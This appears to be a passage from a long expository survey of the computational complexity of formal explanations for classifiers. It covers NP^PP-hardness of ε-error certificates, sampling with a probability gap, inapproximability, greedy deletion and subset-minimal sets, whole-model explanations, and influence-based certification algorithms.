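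A set that holds neither feature leaves the clause true with probability 3/4. If it did this for three clauses, all three would be true with probability 27/64, which is less than 1/2. A successful set can therefore leave at most two clauses unsecured, which frees at most two features for use elsewhere. To make those two features useless elsewhere, the construction replaces every other variable, including t, with the XOR of three new features. Holding two of the three leaves the third random, so their XOR is random too. Using the two features to secure the unsecured clauses is therefore at least as good. The running example now has 13 features, with k = 2, and the best choice is to hold v and the partner of u.

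The last step is to move the threshold from "more than 1/2" to "at least δ". For δ above 1/2, the proof uses OR with a function Π of new bits, built as before. If δ = 0.9, for example, Π should be true with probability just under 0.8. A set that previously gave exactly 1/2 now gives 0.5 + 0.5 · P(Π), which is just under 0.9, and a set that gave even slightly more than 1/2 reaches 0.9. For δ of at most 1/2, the proof uses AND instead.

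The new bits are also features, so the proof must ensure that holding them brings no advantage. They are all 0 in the input, and Π is monotone, meaning that changing one of its bits from 0 to 1 never makes it false. Holding a new bit at 0 therefore cannot raise the probability.

The proof so far is about the probability that the circuit outputs 1, but an explanation must keep the output the same, and the circuit may output 0 at the input to be explained. To guarantee an output of 1 there, the construction combines the circuit, through a final OR, with a long AND of additional features that are all 1 in the input. When the features take random values, this AND is almost never true, even if k of its features are held at 1. The rare cases where it is true could still lift a probability just below δ over the threshold, so the construction first uses another function like Π to ensure that no probability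 is that close below δ.

All these additions have polynomial size, so a fast algorithm for δ-Relevant-Input would also solve E-Maj-Sat quickly.

### Why a weaker demand makes a harder problem

Every certificate is also an ε-error certificate, so allowing error never makes the smallest set larger. But it does make deciding the size of that set harder, moving the problem from Σ₂ᵖ to NP^PP, which contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ.

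When a small error is allowed, checking a set requires counting its counterexamples. A single counterexample rules out an exact certificate, but an ε-error certificate may have some. With 80 free features and ε = 1/4, a set qualifies with 2⁷⁸ counterexamples but not with 2⁷⁸ + 1.

In the worst case, allowing a small error does not make the problem easier, because an unrelated part of the circuit can account for almost all of the permitted error. Suppose f is a circuit with f(x) = 1, and a new circuit joins it by AND with a function Π of new bits. Π is true with probability barely above δ, the probability with which a certificate must preserve the output. A long AND again makes the output 1 at the input to be explained. If a set is an exact certificate for f, the new circuit keeps its output with probability barely above δ. If the set has a counterexample, the probability drops below δ. An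 algorithm for ε-error certificates would therefore also find the size of the smallest exact certificate.

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time with an oracle for #P, the class of exact counting problems. A PP oracle works equally well, because a series of majority questions is enough to find the exact count.

*A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a short proof in two parts. The first connects searching with parity, using a randomized procedure from Valiant and Vazirani that turns a formula into a list of formulas. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, so is every formula in the list. If it is satisfiable, then with high probability some formula in the list has exactly one satisfying assignment. Since one is odd and zero is even, an oracle that decides whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying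 assignments is enough to solve SAT with high probability. Fortnow then extends this from NP to every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The second part replaces the random choices and the parity questions with exact counting. It uses the polynomial g(m) = 3m² − 2m³, which turns every even number into a multiple of 4 and every odd number into one more than a multiple of 4. Applying g repeatedly replaces 4 with 16, then 256, and so on. After enough applications, one can add up the results for all the random choices and divide by a large power of 2. Each odd count adds 1 to the remainder and each even count adds 0, so the remainder is the number of random choices that led to an odd count.

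Therefore, δ-Relevant-Input is not in Σ₂ᵖ unless the hierarchy collapses to that level. Littman and colleagues note that NP^PP lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so δ-Relevant-Input is in PSPACE too. An algorithm can try every set and every completion in turn, which takes exponential time but reuses the same memory.

The theorem excludes δ = 1 because checking a set then requires no counting. The problem becomes finding exact certificates, which is in Σ₂ᵖ, so it could be NP^PP-complete only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed. The step of the hardness proof that changes the threshold also fails at δ = 1. The OR of f and Π is true with probability P(f) + (1 − P(f)) · P(Π), which equals 1 only if f or Π is always true, so no choice of Π makes the OR always true exactly when P(f) is more than 1/2. *Probabilistic Linear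 Explanations* (2026) still lists the two cases separately, with NP^PP-hardness for neural networks in general and Σ₂ᵖ-hardness at a threshold of 1. When δ = 0, the problem is trivial because every set qualifies.

The counting is hard only when a probability is extremely close to the threshold. The twins in the hardness proof create such cases. When a set contains one twin from each of m pairs, all the pairs agree with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the margin of any majority in the original formula shrinks by that factor. Detecting that margin by sampling would take on the order of 4ᵐ trials, which is more than 10³⁰ for m = 50.

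Wäldchen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that practical interpretation algorithms must solve their problem and are subject to its hardness. A method that samples is not meant to distinguish 0.9 from 0.9 − 2⁻⁵⁰, and few users would want it to. They concede this later in the paper, where they find it impractical to base their argument on exact probabilities and introduce a probability gap. With the gap, sampling is enough to check a set, but finding a small one is still hard. For Anchors, which does not sample uniformly, they only conjecture that their results carry over to many of the distributions it might use.

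### Other problems of the same difficulty

Planning under uncertainty is also NP^PP-complete. Littman and colleagues illustrate it with the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works with probability 1/2, and building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. The plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 0.4375. When a compact description covers many possible situations, deciding whether a given sequence of actions succeeds with more than a required probability is PP-complete. Deciding whether some sequence of limited length does so is NP^PP-complete. The sequence corresponds to the set of features, and the random effects of the actions correspond to the features left free.

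*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) proves the same for a diagnosis problem, which is to find the most probable combination of working and broken parts given a machine's symptoms. The paper uses a Bayesian network, a compact description of how the probabilities of many variables depend on one another. Some variables, such as the signals between the parts, remain hidden, so computing the probability of each combination requires adding up the probabilities of all possible hidden values.

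In the diagnosis problem, the hidden variables and the parts to diagnose each contribute to the complexity. The yes-or-no version is NP-complete if no variables are hidden. It is PP-complete if there are no parts to diagnose, because the only task left is to calculate the probability of the symptoms. If the number of hidden variables grows only logarithmically, an algorithm can sum over all their values directly, and the problem is in NP. If the number of parts grows only logarithmically, an algorithm can go through all the combinations and ask a PP oracle about each.

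Researchers disagree about how discouraging NP^PP-completeness is. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) concludes that it makes computing the smallest ε-error certificates largely infeasible in practice. Marques-Silva, a co-author, rejects the same conclusion for NP-hard problems because SAT solvers do so well on them. The two positions are compatible because a SAT solver looks for one counterexample rather than counting them all. Littman and colleagues were more hopeful in 1998. They thought heuristics developed for NP might also work for PP, because early experiments had found that random PP problems resemble random NP problems in some respects.

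## How much does sampling help?

To avoid exact counting, Wäldchen and colleagues define a version of the problem that leaves cases close to the threshold δ open. It has one more parameter, the probability gap γ. Given a circuit f, an input x and a number k, the answer must be

- yes, if some set of at most k features keeps the output with probability at least δ;
- no, if every set of at most k features keeps it with probability below δ − γ.

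If the best set falls between these two values, either answer is acceptable.

The running example is Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ at the input (1,1,1), with δ = 0.9. Holding x₁ or x₂ alone keeps the output with probability 3/4, the highest for any single feature. With γ = 0.1, the answer for k = 1 must be no, because 3/4 is below δ − γ = 0.8. With γ = 0.2, either answer is acceptable, because 3/4 lies between δ − γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. For k = 2, the answer is yes for both values of γ, because {1,2} is an exact certificate. An algorithm that looks for the smallest size must therefore return 2 when γ = 0.1, but may return 1 or 2 when γ = 0.2.

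### Checking one set

To check a set S, we hold its features at their values and run the classifier N times, drawing the other features at random each time. The set passes if the share of runs that give the original output is at least δ − γ/2, the middle of the gap.

The test can go wrong only if the observed share misses the true probability by at least γ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, limits the chance of such a miss in the harmful direction to e^(−Nγ²/2). This is at most 1/3 when

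N = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉.

For γ = 0.05, the formula gives 879 samples. With δ = 0.9, a set passes if at least 770 of the 879 runs keep the output. The formula does not depend on the number of features n, so 879 samples are enough for 20 features or 20 million, although each run takes longer on a larger classifier.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it has to hold for every probability. In this example, the true chance of error is about 2% at most, well below the guaranteed 1/3. Lowering the guaranteed error to one in a million takes 11,053 samples. Narrowing the gap γ has a larger effect, since the number of samples grows with 1/γ². At γ = 0.01, the formula gives 21,973 samples even for a guaranteed error of 1/3.

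The test never looks inside the classifier, and it works for any distribution from which one can draw the free features. (If the probability is a share of a finite dataset, one can simply go through the dataset and count.)

### What remains after the counting has gone

The problem is NP^PP-complete without a gap. With a gap, an algorithm can guess a set of at most k features and check it by sampling, which puts the problem in NP^BPP. The check is unreliable for sets whose probability lies inside the gap, but this doesn't affect the algorithm's correctness, because at least one set passes reliably when the answer must be yes, and no set of at most k features lies inside the gap when it must be no.

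NP^BPP would equal NP if P = BPP, meaning that randomness could be removed from every fast algorithm. John Gill, who defined BPP in the 1970s, conjectured that P ≠ BPP. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), an overwhelming number of computer scientists now believe that P = BPP, largely because of a theorem that Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997. The theorem shows that P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, an assumption that most theorists find easy to believe.

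The proof uses such a hard problem to stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. There are only polynomially many short seeds, so an algorithm can try them all and average the results. Here, a fixed list of completions would replace the random ones. The set S would then be a short proof that a deterministic algorithm could check, as NP requires.

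Whether P = BPP is still open. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a related result, released by OpenAI in October, that algorithms whose memory is logarithmic in the length of the input can solve no more problems with randomness than without it. This result does not cover the sampling test, which needs more memory because it stores a whole random input.

Even without this conjecture, a SAT solver can do the search. We draw one batch of random inputs and use it to test every candidate set S, overwriting the features in S with their values from x. With a batch of 2(n ln 2 + ln 3)/γ² inputs, the probability that the test gives a wrong result for any of the 2ⁿ sets is at most 1/3. For 100 features and γ = 0.05, that is 56,331 inputs. A single call to the solver then determines whether some set of at most k features passes the test on this batch. For exact certificates, no such method exists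 unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The formula for that single call is long because it contains a copy of the circuit for each input in the batch. A circuit of 1,000 gates would give more than 56 million variables, one for each gate in each copy. The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't help here, because its running time depends on the number of variables, and with this many, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ sets is faster. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT also creates too many variables.

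### Approximating the smallest size

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper by the same group, treats the hardness of approximation as more relevant in practice than NP^PP-completeness. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that approximation remains hard even with the gap between γ and δ. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, every γ with 0 ≤ γ < δ, and every α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest size within a factor of n^(1−α) unless P = NP. This holds even for algorithms that only estimate the size and don't produce a set.

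The proof is a reduction from SAT. Given a formula with r variables, the construction replaces each variable uᵢ with an AND of q new features, its copies, and sets them all to 1 in the input to be explained. Holding all q copies at 1 makes uᵢ true. Leaving them random almost always makes uᵢ false, because they are all 1 with probability only 2^(−q). A choice of features to hold thus corresponds to an assignment in which the variables whose copies we hold are true and the rest are false.

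As in the NP^PP-hardness proof, a final OR with an AND of extra features guarantees an output of 1 at the input to be explained. Here there are m′ + p extra features, all equal to 1 in that input. An explanation could also keep the output at 1 by fixing extra features, but it would have to fix many of them, because each one left free halves the probability that the AND is true.

If the formula has 10 variables, with δ = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and α = 1/2, the quantities in the proof have the following values.

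- The number of copies is q = ⌈log₂(r/(1 − δ))⌉ = ⌈log₂ 100⌉ = 7. A free variable comes out true with probability 1/128, so the chance that any of up to ten free variables does so is at most 10/128, or 7.8%, which is within the permitted 10%.
- All the copies together number k′ = 7 · 10 = 70.
- The number p ensures that holding m′ of the extra features is not enough. It must satisfy 2^(−p) < δ − γ = 0.8, so p = 1.
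- The number m′ must exceed k′ · n^(1−α), so that an approximate answer cannot blur the difference between the two cases. The proof's formula gives m′ = (2k′)² + 1 = 19,601.

The classifier has 70 + 19,601 + 1 = 19,672 features, and the square root of this number is about 140.

If the formula is satisfiable, we can hold the copies of the variables that are true in a satisfying assignment, which takes at most 70 features and keeps the output at 1 with probability at least 0.92. If the formula is unsatisfiable, its half of the circuit always outputs 0, and only the long AND can keep the output at 1. Leaving even one of the extra features free lowers the probability to 1/2, so a successful set must hold all 19,602 extra features.

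| | Formula satisfiable | Formula unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest successful set | at most 70 | 19,602 |
| Possible answers of an algorithm with factor 140 | at most 9,800 | at least 19,602 |

Such an algorithm's answer would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable. With 10 variables, this is easy to check directly by trying all 1,024 assignments. But the number of assignments doubles with each added variable, while the construction stays polynomial in the number of variables.

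With a gap of 0.1, sampling needs only 220 runs of the classifier to test any proposed set. All the difficulty in this example comes from finding a suitable set, because rejecting one set gives little information about which to try next.

The reduction depends on holding more features sometimes making an ε-error certificate worse. If we treat Φ as the SAT formula and give each of its three variables five copies, holding no features keeps the output with probability 97%, because x₃ is almost always false. Holding the five copies of x₃ makes x₃ true while x₁ and x₂ stay almost always false, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Without such reversals, we could satisfy the formula simply by making every variable true. Wäldchen and colleagues regard these reversals as natural. In their example, a classifier labels a picture of a cat and a dog "cat", and a set of pixels that shows the cat supports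 the label less well once it also includes the dog.

### Which classifiers and algorithms the theorem covers

Bassan and colleagues extend the theorem to ReLU networks. Their lemma has the full factor n^(1−α), but the theorem it supports states only n^(1/2−α). They describe the original result as one about CNF classifiers. This is correct, although the circuit in the proof is not a CNF formula, because if the reduction starts from 3-SAT, one can multiply out the ANDs and ORs to get a CNF formula of polynomial size. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that limiting a network's depth doesn't avoid the hardness here either.

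They also write that a representation that makes counting easy would not by itself remove the hardness of approximation. One such representation is the binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests in which branches can rejoin. Their proof does not establish this hardness for decision diagrams, because it needs a formula whose satisfiability is hard to determine, and a decision diagram's satisfiability is easy to determine.

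The theorem as stated covers only deterministic algorithms, but sampling is randomized. The same reduction also rules out randomized approximation algorithms, assuming NP is not contained in BPP. If P = BPP, this assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

### How large the hard cases are

The factor n^(1−α) describes growth as n increases, and it can mislead about classifiers of a given size. In the example above, a classifier needed almost 20,000 features to encode a formula with 10 variables. Factors closer to n require far more features. With α = 0.1 instead of 1/2, encoding the same 10 variables would take about 3 × 10²¹ features. An algorithm could therefore come within a factor of n^0.9 of the smallest size on every classifier that fits in a computer's memory without contradicting anything most theorists believe.

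Ruling out smaller factors allows much harder formulas. Setting m′ = c · k′ is enough to rule out a fixed factor c. The table shows the largest formulas that then fit into 20,000 features, again with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1.

| Guaranteed factor | Variables in the SAT formula | Features in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 19,969 |
| 10 | 165 | 19,966 |
| 100 | 24 | 19,393 |

A computer can try all assignments to 24 variables in moments, so at this size the reduction is no evidence against a guarantee of factor 100. It does count against a guarantee of factor 2, because an algorithm with that guarantee could decide every formula with 512 variables.

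For a fixed factor, the number of features is proportional to r log r, only slightly more than the number of variables. Until October 2026, one could therefore argue from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that achieving even a factor of 2 takes time nearly exponential in n. The refutation of the hypothesis removed that argument, and assuming P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time. The lower bound may still be true, since, as Computational Complexity notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

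## Is it easier to find an explanation that merely cannot be shortened?

Even approximating the smallest size is hard, but a user may accept a subset-minimal certificate, which contains no unnecessary features. If the output must never change, such certificates are much easier to find, because dropping features one at a time is enough. If a small error is allowed, this method can fail, and the problem becomes hard even for decision trees.

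### Dropping features one at a time

Greedy deletion, the procedure from the first section, goes through the features in turn and drops each one if the remaining features still form a certificate. One pass of n checks is enough because exact certificates are monotone, meaning that adding features to a certificate always gives another certificate. Suppose the procedure keeps feature 5 because the other remaining features are not a certificate without it. Later deletions only shrink that set, and a subset of a set that is not a certificate cannot be one either, so feature 5 is still needed at the end. The same holds for every feature the procedure keeps, so the final set is subset-minimal.

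Each check takes linear time for a decision tree and one call to a SAT solver for a circuit. For a circuit, n calls therefore find a subset-minimal certificate, but even a polynomial number is probably not enough to find a minimum-size one. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, trace greedy deletion back at least to Valiant and note that some authors see it in works from the 19th century.

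But the result can be far too long. Blanc and colleagues show this with the addressing function, which works like a small computer memory. Its input is r data bits and log₂ r address bits, and it outputs the data bit at the position given by the address. With 1,024 data bits, there are 10 address bits. For every input, the address and the data bit it selects form a certificate, so Cert(f) is only 11.

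If an input's data bits are all 1, the 1,024 data bits together are a certificate, because the output is 1 whatever the address is. None of them can be dropped, since the address could point to the missing bit, which could be 0. Blanc and colleagues write that any values of the data bits will do, but the values must all be equal. Greedy deletion drops all ten address bits and keeps 1,024 features if it tries the address bits first, but it ends with 11 features if it tries the data bits first. For this kind of function, Cert(f) grows like log n, while the longer certificate contains almost all n features.

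For monotone functions, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, a subset-minimal certificate never has more than Cert(f) features. Let S be a subset-minimal certificate for an input with output 1. Every feature in S has the value 1, because S would not need a feature with the value 0: raising it to 1 could not change the output to 0. By the same argument, the input that has 1s exactly on S has all its subset-minimal certificates inside S. No proper subset of S is a certificate, since S is subset-minimal. S is therefore the smallest certificate for that input, so it has at most Cert(f) features. The argument for output 0 is symmetric.

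This bound depends on the worst input, which may need many more features than the input being explained. An example is the input whose features are all 1 in (x₁ AND … AND x₁₀₀₀) OR x₁₀₀₁, a monotone version of the earlier thousand-feature example.

The weaker guarantee was enough for Valiant's algorithm for learning monotone DNF formulas and for Dana Angluin's later work on the same problem. In a monotone DNF without redundant parts, each subset-minimal certificate for output 1 is one of the formula's terms. When a learner finds an input with output 1 that its current formula gets wrong, it can shorten that input by greedy deletion and add the result as a new term. Each check needs only one evaluation of the function, with the features in S set to 1 and all others set to 0.

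### What goes wrong when errors are allowed

Exact certificates are monotone, but ε-error certificates, as the earlier hardness proofs showed, are not. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three features in which greedy deletion gets stuck. One function that behaves this way outputs 0 if exactly one of its three bits is 0, and 1 otherwise. At the input (1,1,1), the probability of keeping the output depends only on how many features we hold:

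| Features held | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5/8 |

Let the threshold δ be 0.6. Dropping any one of the three features lowers the probability to 1/2, so greedy deletion stops immediately and returns all three. But the empty set gives a probability of 5/8, so the smallest explanation has size 0.

With more features, the same rule makes greedy deletion fail as badly as possible. If m features are free, exactly one of them is 0 with probability m/2ᵐ. With 100 features, dropping any one still lowers the probability of keeping the output to 1/2, so greedy deletion returns all 100 for every threshold above 1/2. Yet the empty set keeps the output with probability 1 − 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost 1. A probability gap does not help, because 1/2 may be far below the threshold. With δ = 0.99, the procedure would have to drop at least ten features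 at once to reach another set that qualifies.

Izza and colleagues therefore also study a weaker goal. They call a set locally minimal if it reaches the threshold but removing any single feature would put it below the threshold. In the examples above, the full set is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

Greedy deletion finds a locally minimal set if it repeats its passes until it can drop nothing more. The algorithm that Izza and colleagues give makes only one pass, so it can stop too early. This happens in the running example, Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ at (1,1,1), again with δ = 0.6. Dropping feature 1 or feature 2 from the full set lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps both, then drops feature 3 and ends with {1,2}. A second pass can drop feature 1, because {2} keeps the output with probability 3/4, and then feature 2, because the empty set keeps it with probability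 5/8. Repeating the passes takes at most on the order of n² checks.

For decision trees, this procedure runs in polynomial time. In the experiments of Izza and colleagues, the locally minimal sets were subset-minimal, with rare exceptions. If the procedure starts from an exact certificate instead of the full input, the result can be no longer than that certificate. For a decision tree, a solver can then search inside the result for a smaller qualifying set.

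### Why decision trees are already hard

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal ε-error certificate for every decision tree. The free features are independent and uniform, and the threshold δ = 1 − ε is part of the input. The paper leaves open whether the problem is also hard for a fixed threshold such as 0.9. (For minimum-size sets, it proves hardness for every fixed δ above 0.)

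The difficulty in this result comes entirely from finding the set, not from counting. Summing over the leaves that have the right output and are consistent with the fixed features gives the exact probability for a given set. A leaf with k free features on its path contributes (1/2)^k to the sum.

The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all directly linked to one another. Arenas and colleagues turn this into a problem about formulas whose clauses have at most two literals. Some of the variables have fixed values and the rest are random, and the problem is to decide whether some of the fixed variables can be made random too without lowering the expected number of true clauses. This is difficult because a value that makes some clauses true can make others false.

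A decision tree can turn the expected number of true clauses into a probability. Its first tests use extra random features to select one of the m clauses, and its later tests evaluate that clause. The tree therefore outputs 1 with probability equal to the expected number divided by m. Erasing values without lowering the expected number now means dropping features without lowering this probability. A longer construction shows that an algorithm that finds subset-minimal ε-error certificates would answer this question.

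Greedy deletion still works for monotone classifiers whose probabilities are easy to compute, including monotone decision trees. Suppose the output is 1, and both S and some smaller set inside S reach the threshold. If S holds a feature at 0, dropping that feature cannot lower the probability. If S holds all its features at 1, holding more of them never lowers the probability, so every set between the smaller one and S also reaches the threshold. In both cases, the procedure can drop a single feature from S, so it stops only when no smaller set inside S reaches the threshold.

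### Explaining the whole model

One can also ask which features matter to a model's decisions in general, rather than to a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, consider sets of features that are exact certificates for every input, meaning that whatever values the features take, those values determine the output.

For this kind of explanation, a subset-minimal set is also a minimum-size set, because every model has exactly one subset-minimal set. Suppose S and T both determine the output, and let x and z be two inputs that agree on the features S and T share. Some third input agrees with x on all of S and with z on all of T. It must have the same output as both x and z, so x and z have the same output. The shared features therefore also determine the output, so S and T cannot both be subset-minimal unless they are the same set. The unique subset-minimal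 set consists of every feature that can change the output for at least one input.

Having only one candidate makes the search easier for ReLU networks and decision trees. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some set of at most k features determines the output for every input is coNP-complete, whereas the same question about one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For decision trees, the question is in P for every input and NP-complete for one input. For linear classifiers, explaining the whole model is harder. It is coNP-complete, while explaining one decision takes polynomial time.

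These explanations are often too long to be useful, because a pixel that affects the output for a single possible image must be in the set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* therefore allows errors. Draw an input x at random, and then draw a second input from those that agree with x on S. The value of S is the probability that the two inputs have the same output, and S explains the model if this value is at least δ. For the running example Φ with uniform features, the values are:

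| Features in S | Value of S |
|---|---|
| none | 17/32 |
| {1} or {2} | 18/32 |
| {1,2} | 20/32 |
| {3} | 26/32 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | 28/32 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 |

Adding a feature never lowers this value, whatever the distribution of inputs. S divides the inputs into groups whose members have the same values on S. If a share p of a group has output 1, two random members have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². A further binary feature splits the group into two parts, which contain fractions P₁ and P₀ of its members. If shares g₁ and g₀ of these parts have output 1, the probability of equal outputs rises by 2P₁P₀(g₁ − g₀)², which is never negative.

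The three-bit function on which greedy deletion got stuck shows the effect of averaging. For the decision at (1,1,1), holding the first bit lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/2. But a larger gain among the inputs whose first bit is 0 raises the average for the whole model from 17/32 to 18/32.

Because the value is monotone, greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation of the whole model in one pass. (The algorithm printed in *Unifying Formal Explanations* stops as soon as one feature is indispensable, but the proof requires it to continue until all remaining features are.) The paper shows that each check takes polynomial time in two settings:

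- The model is a decision tree and the features are independent. One can then compute the value by going through all pairs of leaves.
- The model is any classifier that runs in polynomial time, and the inputs come from a finite dataset in which every row is equally likely. One can then compare all pairs of rows.

For decision trees with uniform features, this contrasts directly with the theorem of Arenas and colleagues. Explaining the whole model is easy but explaining a single decision is hard, even though the models and the distribution are the same.

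The dataset version covers neural networks, but it can produce worthless explanations. If the dataset includes a customer number that differs in every row, each row agrees only with itself on that feature, so the customer number alone has value 1. It counts as a perfect explanation of every model, including models that ignore it. Any measurement precise enough to differ in every row has the same effect.

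Allowing errors also means the subset-minimal set is no longer unique. For the majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of its n bits are 1, some thresholds give about 2ⁿ/√n different subset-minimal sets.

### How close to the smallest size?

*Unifying Formal Explanations* approximates the smallest explanation of a whole model by greedy addition, which starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the value most until the value reaches δ. How well this works depends on how the features interact. In the table above, feature 2 raises the value by 1/32 when added to the empty set, by 2/32 when added to {1} or {3}, and by 4/32 when added to {1,3}. A function is supermodular if the gain from adding a feature never shrinks as the set grows, and submodular if the gain never grows.

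The paper proves that the value is supermodular if the features are independent. Supermodularity can fail when features are correlated, because one may substitute for another. In the paper's counterexample, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁. Adding x₂ to the empty set raises the value from 0.52 to 0.60, but adding it to {1} does not raise the value.

Contrastive explanations of the whole model follow the opposite pattern. They are evaluated by redrawing the features in a set, keeping the others fixed, and measuring how often the output changes. This probability is 1 minus the value of the fixed features, so it is monotone, and with independent features it is submodular. Laurence Wolsey's 1982 result on greedy addition for such functions implies that, for a dataset with |D| rows and independent features, the set found is at most O(ln |D|) times as large as the smallest.

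For sets that preserve the output, the paper states a similar guarantee with an extra term for how much the gains vary. But growing gains are a problem for greedy addition, which misses features that are useful only together. Consider a classifier with uniform features that outputs the parity of two bits a and b if a third bit c is 1, and the majority of 99 other bits if c is 0. For δ = 3/4, the set {a, b, c} is enough. Greedy addition never chooses a or b, because neither helps without the other, and ends up with c and all 99 other bits.

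The paper's formula cannot be right as printed, because for models with two classes it never exceeds a fixed constant, while the error in this example grows with the number of majority bits. (The formula divides by the gains of single features, some of which are zero here. Making a and b slightly more likely to be 1 than 0 avoids this without changing the outcome.)

Both guarantees also assume a finite dataset with independent features, which is rare. If k features vary and are exactly independent, every combination of their values must occur in the dataset, which takes at least 2ᵏ rows. A dataset of a million rows can therefore have at most 19 such features. One can then find the smallest set exactly by trying every subset, since there are no more subsets than rows. If the features are independent but the distribution is not a finite dataset, one generally has to estimate the values for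 a neural network by sampling. The paper leaves open how to guarantee minimality with such estimates.

### A single decision and a single data point

For explanations of one decision, *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that finding a subset-minimal set is NP-hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, even if the dataset has only one row. It also states that no bounded approximation of the smallest size is possible in this case unless P = NP. For sets that preserve the output, "bounded" must mean a factor that does not grow with n, since the full set of features always preserves the output.

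In the hardness proof for subset-minimal sets, the free features take their values from the single row, even if that row disagrees with the input on S. This is the requirement with fixed default values that Bassan, Eliav and Gur studied. To see why it is hard, let the row be all 0s and the input all 1s, and take a formula that is false when all its variables are 1. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all features are 1. Holding S fixed gives the classifier 1s on S and 0s elsewhere, so choosing S amounts to choosing an assignment. A proper subset of the features keeps the output at 1 exactly when it corresponds to a satisfying assignment. The full set is therefore subset-minimal only if the formula is unsatisfiable, so an algorithm that finds subset-minimal sets would solve SAT.

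The polynomial-time result for whole models fills in the free features differently, using only rows that agree with x on S. Under this method, if a dataset had only one row, the empty set would perfectly explain the decision about that row. Part of the contrast the paper draws for neural networks therefore comes from the change in how the free features get their values. This does not affect the contrast for decision trees, because both results use the same uniform distribution for the free features.

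## What can a randomized algorithm do with a SAT solver?

Greedy deletion needs only n calls to a SAT solver, but on the addressing function it can return 1,024 features when 11 are enough. Even approximating the size of the smallest certificate for a given input is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so Blanc and colleagues set a more lenient size limit. In their certification problem, an algorithm receives a circuit f and an input x, and must return an exact certificate for f at x whose size is at most some fixed power of Cert(f).

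Cert(f) is the certificate size for the worst input, so it does not depend on x. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 features but outputs the AND of the first 50. If feature 3 is 0 and all others are 1, feature 3 alone is a certificate. But the all-ones input needs all of the first 50 features, so Cert(f) = 50, and an algorithm for the certification problem is allowed to return 50 features for either input.

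Even with this leniency, the parity construction described earlier shows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Blanc and colleagues also prove the stronger result that it is NP-hard to distinguish a constant function from one where every certificate for every input contains at least a fixed fraction of all features.

Blanc and colleagues found an algorithm in BPP^NP that, with high probability, returns a certificate of O(Cert(f)⁵) features. It works for any classifier that can be written as a polynomial-size circuit, including ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs and limited-precision weights. The result is surprising because the problem has the "there is, for all" form that defines NP^NP, so one would expect it to stay hard even with a SAT solver.

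### Which feature matters most?

The algorithm builds its certificate from influential features. The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the output, for a uniformly random input. In the running example Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃, flipping x₃ changes the output unless x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so x₃ has influence 3/4. Flipping x₁ changes the output only when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, so x₁ has influence 1/4, and by symmetry so does x₂.

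Random sampling estimates these numbers well unless the function is almost constant. In an AND of n features, flipping one changes the output only if all the others are 1, so each has influence 2^(1−n). For n = 50, that is about one input in 560 trillion. In the classifier above, with 50 relevant features out of 1,000, sampling would estimate every influence as 0, and the algorithm might spend its first 950 steps on features that the circuit ignores. More careful sampling would not fix this. Ordinary influences can be estimated without an oracle, so an algorithm that solved the certification problem with such estimates alone would place NP inside BPP.

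Blanc and colleagues correct for this with balanced influence, the probability that flipping a feature changes the output for an input drawn in two steps. The first step chooses an output, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the second draws an input uniformly from those with that output.

For the AND of n features, half the draws give the all-ones input, where every flip changes the output. The other half come from the 2ⁿ − 1 inputs with output 0, and for any given feature only one of these turns into all ones when that feature flips. The balanced influence is therefore

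1/2 + 1/(2(2ⁿ − 1)),

which is almost exactly 1/2. Features that the circuit ignores have balanced influence 0, so they are now easy to tell apart from the others.

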